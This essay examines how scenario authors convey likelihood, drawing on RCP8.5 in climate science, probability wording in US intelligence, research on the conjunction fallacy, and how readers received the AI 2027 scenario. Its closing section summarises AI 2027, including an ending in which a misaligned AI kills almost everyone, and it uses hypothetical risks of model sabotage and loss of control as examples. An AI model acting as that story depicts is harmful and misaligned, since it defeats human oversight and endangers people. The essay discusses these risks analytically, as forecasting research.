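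A May 2025 White House executive order on "gold-standard science" listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of highly misleading science. The order described the scenario as a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and cited scientists' warnings against presenting it as likely. These points largely matched what Hausfather and Peters had written in 2020.

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues announced that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had "become implausible" and that the next set of scenarios would leave them out. The ScenarioMIP team released the final data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

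| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming in 2100, middle estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI, from the 2000 set | Fourth, 2007 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth, 2013–14 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth, 2021–23 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The middle estimates of warming in 2100 for all seven new scenarios lie between 1.6°C and 3.3°C. The High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies, but its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are still about half those in SSP5-8.5. The bottom of the range has risen slightly because emissions didn't fall in the early 2020s, as the most ambitious of the older scenarios had assumed they would.

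On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC had made no such admission. Researchers outside the IPCC develop the scenarios, the IPCC assesses the results, and a scenario isn't a prediction. The IPCC confirmed that it didn't own the scenarios and hadn't published the new paper.

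Their reply is correct about the new scenarios, and correct that a projection isn't wrong merely because its assumptions turn out to be false. But it is only a partial defence of how researchers used RCP8.5. Those who called it business as usual had turned the projection into a forecast of the world without new climate policy, and that forecast looked increasingly wrong. Pielke and Ritchie also hold that the IPCC selected the four pathways and gave RCP8.5 its special status, which would make the IPCC partly responsible for how it was used.

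Schmidt described the new scenarios as a routine update that scientists had expected for years. Each generation of climate models gets new scenarios that start from recent observations, and the latest scenarios match real emissions up to 2023. Pielke welcomed the change as correcting a serious mistake. He compared RCP8.5 to a forecast that his son, who grew from five to six feet between the ages of 12 and 16, would be nine feet tall at 28. His son stopped growing at six feet two, but not because of his good diet and regular check-ups.

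Scientists involved in the new scenarios disagree with Pielke about how plausible RCP8.5 used to be. Chris Smith, a co-author of the ScenarioMIP paper, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and had become implausible because the world slowed the growth of emissions. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that it had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

Van Vuuren's remark is a problem for the case against publishing likelihoods. He led the 2011 paper that introduced the four pathways, and the designers attached no likelihood to any of them at the time. If the designers already thought RCP8.5 improbable, they could have published that rough judgment, which users needed, in a sentence.

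### How much of the change was progress

Warming under SSP5-8.5 is roughly 1.7°C higher than under current policies. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of that difference, and that the remaining 1.0°C comes from starting with a scenario that was never very likely.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain where the figure comes from. They took the no-policy scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report, which on average lead to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. A provisional version of the new Medium scenario, which keeps policies as they were in 2025, gave 2.8°C:

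3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

The final version of the Medium scenario gives 2.9°C, which would reduce the difference to 0.6°C. The larger uncertainty is how much the world would otherwise have warmed, which Hausfather and colleagues say nobody can know precisely. Their starting point may be too low, because some scenarios in the database reflect the fall in clean energy costs after 2011. Hausfather's earlier assessment put the median no-policy scenario of around 2011 at about 4°C, which would raise the estimate of progress to 1.2°C. Climate Action Tracker, a group that estimates the effect of government policies, has lowered its projection by 1.0°C since 2015.

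Pielke's criticism, by contrast, suggests less progress. If almost all the older scenarios exaggerated future coal use, so did their average. With a more realistic starting point of, say, 3.2°C, the progress would be only 0.4°C.

It's also hard to say how much of the progress came from climate policy. Pielke sees the fall in solar costs as part of a fifty-year trend. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments helped produce that trend, through research in the United States, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and later enormous investment in China. Both could be right, since policies that began decades ago could make falling prices look like a trend that needed no new policy.

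The estimate of 0.7°C also depends on an average that gives every scenario in a database the same weight, as Wigley and Raper did with their scenarios in 2001. Twenty more scenarios with heavy coal use would therefore have made the progress look larger. Hausfather and colleagues are open about the uncertainty, and the average is a much better starting point than RCP8.5, but they had to supply weights because the people who made the scenarios had not done so.

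### Which errors a likelihood would have prevented

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was the mistake that a published likelihood could most easily have prevented. Even a rough statement that the scenario was improbable would have contradicted the label, but it would have had to reach the people who downloaded the data. A 2011 paper had already compared RCP8.5 with other scenarios, but many users probably never read it, and the name "RCP8.5" indicated only how much heating to expect. A description such as "high-end case, unlikely" in the name or the data file would have been harder to miss.

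The designers could also have reduced the problem without assigning likelihoods by including a second, more moderate scenario with no climate policy. Researchers would then have had to choose between the two or use both. Similarly, if the only AI scenario in a set with no new regulation ends in catastrophe, readers may well take catastrophe to be the expected result of adding no new regulation.

With published weights, Wigley and Raper would also not have had to treat every scenario as equally likely. Their results would then have reflected the judgment of people who knew the scenarios well. Those results might not have been more accurate, though, because many experts at the time expected coal use to keep growing.

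A likelihood would not have corrected the coal assumption in RCP8.5, and a precise one might have made the scenario look more reliable than it was. Even perfectly accurate likelihoods would not have made RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 comparable. The two scenarios assumed different populations and economies, so the difference between them would not have measured the effect of climate policy.

Probabilities also go out of date. Researchers finished the scenarios for the IPCC's sixth assessment between 2015 and 2017, using data that ended in 2015. By the time the IPCC published its report on physical science in 2021, several of the years the scenarios projected had passed. A probability from 2011 would have needed revising once coal use levelled off and solar costs fell. Schmidt thinks researchers should update the scenarios every year instead of about once a decade, if funders would pay for it. Probabilities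 would need revising at least as often.

Stating a likelihood probably would not have prevented the political attack. Five years before President Trump's post, the IPCC had said that the highest scenarios had a low likelihood. The White House knew that scientists considered RCP8.5 unlikely, since its order cited their warnings. An earlier and more prominent statement would have left critics less misuse to point to, but they could still have described an abandoned scenario as a failed prediction.

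A likelihood for each emissions scenario could also have misled readers unless they were given likelihoods for warming too. A reader who learns that SSP5-8.5 is very improbable may wrongly conclude that 4°C of warming is too. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at about one in four under the new Medium scenario and about 60% under High.

The new scenarios could lead to a similar misunderstanding. Medium continues current policies, so a bank that needs a single central case will be tempted to use it as a forecast, though Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not the "most likely" scenario. The scenario data don't include experts' views on how much warming is likely, and those views differ. Hausfather thinks governments will probably strengthen their policies, which would lead to less warming than in Medium. But in a 2024 survey he cites, 58% of the IPCC authors who responded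 saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100, which is slightly more warming than Medium's middle estimate.

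## How readers take words and numbers: evidence from intelligence analysis

In March 1951 US intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

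Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between, although they had all agreed to the same sentence. In his 1964 essay on the episode, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on its other estimates too. The people who approve a word such as "low" for an AI company's risk report could also disagree about what it means without realizing it.

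Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching expressions of likelihood to odds. They first tried eleven expressions, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and chose five levels: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, with margins ranging from 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

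Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others argued against it. Kent called these opponents "poets". They thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". Kent admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary.

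Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on each of 41 expressions. The analysts largely agreed on "probably", with 90% choosing a figure within ten points of 75%. They agreed less on "serious possibility", for which only 49% came within ten points of the most common answer and the main spread of answers ran from 25% to 95%.

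Wark's respondents also gave odds for "possibly", although Kent wanted "possible" to imply none, and fewer than a fifth declined to give a figure. The most common answer was 50%, but this may include people who marked a wide range, since Wark recorded a range of 10% to 90% as 50%. He didn't test "plausible", but it is close enough in meaning to "possibly" that officials may well put their own odds on a "plausible" AI scenario, as Schneider expected readers of the climate scenarios to do.

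### The 1976 trial of percentages

In the 1970s, senior officials at the US Defense Department complained about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, his analysts could too. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the trial the agency started that January. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for how likely a judgment was to be right, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material.

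The agency then asked 750 readers of one series of reports for their views, and 128 replied. Most respondents liked the percentages and said they gave them more confidence in the information and in the agency's judgment. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in the series.

The survey is weak evidence that percentages helped. Only 17% of the readers replied, and they reported whether they liked the numbers, which doesn't show that they understood the reports better. Their increased confidence could even support the case against numbers, because adding a percentage doesn't improve the evidence behind a judgment. Several analysts in the trial warned that readers might see more precision than the data justified. The agency also dropped the letters, which had rated the quality of the sources.

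The agency kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for why it stopped, but thinks the departure of the officials who had pushed for the trial was among the main reasons. Interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence in 1977 also showed little demand for numerical scales. A DIA analyst from the period recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that the agency didn't consistently track whether judgments were accurate. Without such records, the agency could not tell whether events it had rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

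### Directive 203

For decades, the analysts who preferred to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers prevailed. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994. In 96% of the key judgments, the wording had no clear numerical equivalent, according to *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016).

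After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, the US agencies adopted common standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set out the current scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express likelihood in words must use these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Chance |
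|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break this rule, because a hurried reader could take "high confidence" as a statement about the odds.

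It is unclear how closely analysts follow the scale. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it, and that analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without consulting the ranges. The piece proposes replacing the seven bands with four. That might make the scale easier to apply, but readers would still have to know what each word meant.

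### Whether readers use the definitions

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to communicate the ranges to readers. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing terms such as "very likely", and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the terms alone, or with a link to the table of ranges, a pop-up that appeared when they moved the mouse over the term, or the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

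Wintle and colleagues then measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share ten points and together cover nineteen, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Where readers could find the range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
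| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it, and those people used it for an average of only two of the eight sentences. An AI report that defines "low" in an appendix would probably be understood little better than one that doesn't define it.

Participants in the brackets group could do well by copying the numbers, so their success shows that they noticed the range, but not that they would use it well in a decision. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found a similar advantage in an experiment with 1,202 people, in which numbers alone and words with numbers both conveyed the intended probability better than words alone.

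The IPCC's terms seem to be harder to understand than the US agencies'. Wintle and colleagues compare their results with two experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, who asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. In one, participants clicked on a link to the definitions only one time in eight, and the average overlap was 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with brackets. In the other, 21% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's range when people saw only the words, 19% with a table, and 30% with brackets. The average best estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44% and 54%, while the IPCC uses the words to mean below 33% and above 66%.

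The IPCC's scale is part of the problem. Readers may not realise that "likely", which means anything above 66%, includes "very likely", which means above 90%. Budescu's participants also read the terms differently depending on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between participants' political orientation and their best estimates for the intelligence sentences. People already have strong views about AI risk, so the climate result may be the better guide to how they would read a report on it.

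An institution can also fit its scale to how people already use probability terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from readers' interpretations. One of their methods put the boundary between two terms at the probability that people were equally likely to associate with either. They found that their climate scale was more effective than the IPCC's. The approach works best for the middle of the scale, because people tend to read extreme terms as less extreme than the writer intended. The risks of AI catastrophe that governments must plan for may well lie at the low end, where the approach works less well.

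### What else words and numbers convey

Words that describe a probability can also imply a recommendation. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probabilities, and that the reverse is true of numbers. An AI company could describe a 15% risk of sabotage by its model as "a real possibility" or as "unlikely", but only the first phrase would encourage a minister to act.

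Numbers are also easier to combine than words, provided they are single figures. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) found that people did more accurate arithmetic with single figures than with words, but that ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 were no better than words. A range in brackets can help a reader understand one judgment, but a reader who wants to average several experts' estimates, or work through a table like Carlsmith's, needs a single figure for each.

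### How numbers affect decisions

A common argument for leaving probabilities out of scenarios is that readers may understand a number and still trust it too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested a version of this argument. They gave 208 national security officials, mostly senior US military officers, three invented proposals: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for local forces in Afghanistan. They randomly assigned officials to read the probabilities either in words or as percentages. The officials then rated on seven-point scales whether they would act, whether they would wait for more information and how confident they were. The experiment also included 1,458 people recruited online, and another 199 officials who read only the hostage proposal.

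| Participants | Effect of percentages on support for acting | Effect on support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | −0.14 (not statistically significant) | +0.32 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | −0.43 | +0.38 |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 | +0.97 |

People who read percentages were less ready to act and more interested in further information, the opposite of what would be expected if percentages created an illusion of rigour. Percentages had no consistent effect on people's confidence in their own decisions.

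Part of the difference may come from the researchers' translation of "likely" as 65%, since participants in Wintle's study took the word to mean about 73 to 75%. The 199 officials read a version of the rescue in which the chance that the hostages were at the suspected site was either "likely" or 65%. Those who read "likely" may have imagined better odds, which would have given them good reason to favor the raid more.

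Friedman and colleagues also point out that caution isn't always right. Hesitation protects the public when the risky action is releasing an AI model, but it could leave people exposed when the decision is whether to pay for a shutdown system. Everyone in the experiment was told the odds in some form, so the results don't show how officials would respond to a scenario with no stated likelihood.

A second experiment tested how well people made estimates themselves, and found that they were less accurate with numbers than with words. Officials and online participants estimated probabilities for 40 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Among officials, those who used percentages had average squared errors 13% larger than those who chose from seven verbal terms. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. People gave extreme answers more often when they used numbers,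 and this overconfidence accounts for an estimated 82% of the gap among online participants, but only 19% among officials. When the researchers scored the words by Directive 203's ranges instead, the gaps fell to 6% and 4%. Among participants with better than median scores, there was no reliable difference between numbers and words.

National security officials are often overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgments from almost 2,000 officials in more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This suggests that organisations should train people before asking them for percentages, since switching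 to words would only make the overconfidence harder to see.

Replacing numbers with words can also discard some of what good forecasters know. Friedman and colleagues cite research on geopolitical forecasting in which analysts could meaningfully distinguish probabilities within a single verbal band. The amount of accuracy lost by rounding to such bands depends on how it is measured. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 78% chance, and an editor changes this to "likely", which a reader takes as 67.5%, the middle of the official range. The expected squared error rises from 0.172 to 0.183, about 6%.

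For a rare catastrophe, the same measure can hide a serious loss of precision. If the forecaster says 1% and the reader takes "almost no chance" as 3%, the middle of its range, the expected squared error rises by only 0.0004. But the reader now thinks the risk is three times as large, and a ministry that would buy a shutdown system if the risk reached 2% would buy it at 3% but not at 1%. Tournament scores may therefore understate how much precision matters for the risks that AI scenarios usually describe.

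### The search for Bin Laden

In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the discussion from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, and most people put it at about 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. A "Red Team" told to challenge the evidence gave the lowest estimate, 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty.

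The advisers had avoided vague words, yet the president found their numbers confusing, partly because people mixed up likelihood and confidence. Accounts of the debate refer to advisers' "confidence level" when they mean the probability that bin Laden was there. A figure of 60% could then mean that strong evidence pointed only slightly towards him, or that the evidence was poor. The other problem was that the president had to combine the figures himself, although the analysts were better placed to judge which deserved more weight.

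Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given him one probability. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, their average is 69%. The Red Team's figure deserves less weight, they argue, because the team had to be sceptical, and this would raise the average further. They would also have given him a judgment of "responsiveness", meaning how far the estimate might move as new information came in. Two of their examples start at 70%:

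- After a month of further study, the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%.
- After a month, there is a 15% chance that analysts will know bin Laden isn't there, a 35% chance that they will know he is, and a 50% chance that they will still say 70%.

In both cases the expected estimate after a month is 70%, but a president has much more reason to wait in the second. A label such as "medium confidence" doesn't reveal this difference.

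The same format would suit AI risk. A company might estimate the chance of a serious sabotage incident at 5%, and add that a planned year of tests has an 80% chance of lowering this estimate to 2% and a 20% chance of raising it to 17%. A government could then see that a release might be worth delaying until the tests were finished.

Another limitation of the single number is that averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence, which was roughly true in the Abbottabad debate. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start out thinking that there is a 5% chance of one country attacking another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher figure than either of them. If the two facts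 are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. AI experts may easily be in this situation, for example when one has seen a company's unpublished safety tests and another knows how weak its computer security is.

The average can also mislead when a risk recurs. Suppose experts are evenly split between an annual risk of zero and one of 10%. The average is 5% a year, which implies a 36% chance of getting through twenty years safely. But if one group is right about every year, the chance is 56%, the average of the 100% and 12% that the two groups' estimates imply. Friedman and Zeckhauser's method still works if the experts give their probability for the whole twenty years, so whoever combines the estimates has to ask the experts about the period that matters for the decision.

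They argue for their proposal from decision theory and don't test whether presidents decide better with a single figure. In *War and Chance*, a review of Friedman's book on the subject, Heard (2019), a CIA officer using a pen name, agrees that officials who ask for probabilities should be prepared to use them properly. But Heard finds the book optimistic about how governments work, since rivalries, existing commitments and domestic politics also shape decisions. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a better number, though it applies equally to words.

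Publishing only the average would also hide the advisers' disagreement. When assessing the Abbottabad evidence, the advisers could discuss it together and discount an estimate that was sceptical by design. But the public has no agreed way of weighting AI experts, so a report should give the individual estimates and the reasons for them alongside any average.

### Standard terms for AI risk

One proposal is for AI safety writers to adopt the IPCC's probability terms, at least in papers for the public. Climate scientists have used the terms for decades in a field that is also controversial, and a shared vocabulary would make reports easier to compare. The proposal comes with the caveat that a plain number is often better.

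Terms with shared definitions would be better than an undefined "low", but the experiments suggest that readers can't be relied on to interpret them correctly. Readers rarely looked up the definitions, and they often misread the IPCC's terms even when the sentence included the numerical ranges. Directive 203's ranges are easier to understand because they don't overlap, but neither its scale nor the IPCC's suits small chances of very large disasters. The UK's risk register is the most detailed for low probabilities.

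| Chance | IPCC term | Directive 203 term | UK register score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely | None, as the scale starts at 1% | 2 out of 5 |
| 3% | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance | 3 out of 5 |
| 8% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | 4 out of 5, "High" |

A reader told that losing control of AI is "very unlikely" may conclude that no precautions are necessary, even if the writer means an 8% chance. Kent likewise noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound more remote than the writer intends. The lowest term on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would describe both a one-in-150 risk and a one-in-a-million risk.

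AI safety writers would do better to put the number first. They might write that the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 is about 8%, then explain in a separate sentence that the evidence is weak and next year's tests could move the estimate to anywhere between 3% and 20%. They could add a standard probability term after the number for readers who want one.

Writers who think nobody can justify a number should say so outright instead of relying on "possible" or "plausible" to imply it. Even then, readers may assign their own probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC stated clearly that it assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and within a year Wigley and Raper had given 35 of them equal weight.

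## How detailed stories change beliefs, and how AI scenarios have been read

The experiments on probability words mostly used single sentences or short proposals, but many AI scenarios are long stories with dates, motives and turning points. Such a story can change how likely an event seems even if it never mentions likelihood.

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the second group's average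 estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in estimates about oil consumption, and in students' estimates about floods.

| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
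| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make this error because they find it easier to judge how likely a cause is to lead to an effect than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks it would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but a forecaster with 30% in mind may give a higher figure. Similarly, a reader of an AI story can accept that a company racing a rival would ignore a warning, but forget to ask how likely the race and the warning were.

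The forecasters' estimates may have another explanation. The two groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger the others had overlooked. In that case 0.14% was the worse estimate. But this can't explain the errors people made when they judged both events. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. The researchers designed their problems to produce such errors, so the results don't show how common the errors are elsewhere.

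Two small changes to the heart-attack question greatly reduced errors. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they counted men out of 100 instead of giving percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11%. Writers of AI scenarios could use the same method by asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures people lose control of AI, and in how many of those it happens as the story describes. The method might work less well for scenarios, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

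Tversky and Kahneman also warn that stories can make an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads one AI takeover story may therefore overestimate the probability of that route and underestimate the combined probability of all the others, so their estimate of the total risk of takeover could be too high or too low.

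### Imagining several futures

Reading several stories instead of one does not necessarily solve the problem. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They worked through how each future might come about and estimated its probability. Only one of the futures for each country could happen, so the probabilities for that country should have added up to no more than 1, but the total was often higher.

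This can happen when an expert revises one estimate at a time. Someone might begin with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. A detailed story about a successful referendum raises their estimate of a breakup to 45%, and one about a constitutional compromise raises their estimate of Canada staying together to 75%. Each change seems reasonable, but the two estimates now add up to 120%.

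The experts most affected were those Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily see how a story could come true. "Hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea, more easily dismissed stories that didn't fit it. The research site CXO Advisory, summarising the book, says the danger of open-mindedness is assigning probabilities that add up to more than one. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, against 19% for hedgehogs. The readiness to change their minds that helped foxes learn from events also made them vulnerable to stories, which contain no new evidence unless they show a way the outcome could happen that the reader had missed.

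A reader who estimates the probability of each scenario in a set, such as the OECD's four AI trajectories, can at least notice when the estimates add up to more than 100% and reduce them, but someone who has read a single story has no such check.

Defenders of scenarios reply that most people are already too sure of one future, so a story that makes them less certain helps them. That is plausible for the national security officials whose "90%" statements were true about 60% of the time. The best evidence comes from a later forecasting tournament involving Tetlock, in which forecasters received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked. But the scenario training also taught them to question assumptions, consider best and worst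 cases, and make their probabilities add up to 100%. The result therefore supports having people build several scenarios and keep track of the odds, but offers little support for giving them one vivid scenario written by somebody else.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a single vivid story with numbers attached. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing China, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

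The introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story the team's "best guess" and says "Our goal is predictive accuracy", though it also calls the story one of many possible futures. Boxes in the text warn that the forecast is much less reliable after 2026, and that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than shown. The first footnote adds that the team's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was somewhat later than the story's, which was "something like our mode". By AGI they mean AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast.

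A forecast's mode is the single most likely year, and its median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in each of the next three years, and 50% later or never. The median is the end of 2030. The mode is 2027, so the forecaster can correctly call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive then.

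The details were less likely still. Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, asked Lifland, one of the main authors, how literally to take them. Lifland said the team had tried to get the most important points right and then made the story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He recalled giving the AI's specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, and said many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the ending in which it kills nearly everyone.

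Lifland also explained why they couldn't simply choose the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely thing in any given month is that it doesn't. But over two years, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

A story made only of the most likely months would therefore be unrealistically calm. Lifland thinks his team's story probably had too few surprises, though adding more surprises would have given critics more improbable events to attack.

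### How people read it

The scenario reached a large audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), although that doesn't show whether he believed its dates. In May 2025, the New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Lifland told Filan that the reaction was mostly positive and that many people had rightly come to take fast progress more seriously. But more of them than he expected focused on the year, which he blames partly on the title. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping to start a debate, but the entries disappointed him.

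The authors' own dates kept moving, at first later and then earlier.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2027 |
| April 2025, publication | His median is 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | His median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
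| November 2026 | The team gives AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 |

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model with later dates, and in January several news outlets ran stories about a failed or postponed apocalypse. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) claimed Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, almost everyone dies in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030. Other reports were more careful. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, described extinction as one possible ending, and The Independent correctly called 2027 the "most likely year".

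The authors replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected to stories that implied they had been confident about 2027, and pointed out that several outlets had compared their old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by between two and three years since publication. Some outlets had also attributed to Kokotajlo results that came from Lifland's settings in the team's forecasting model. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently.

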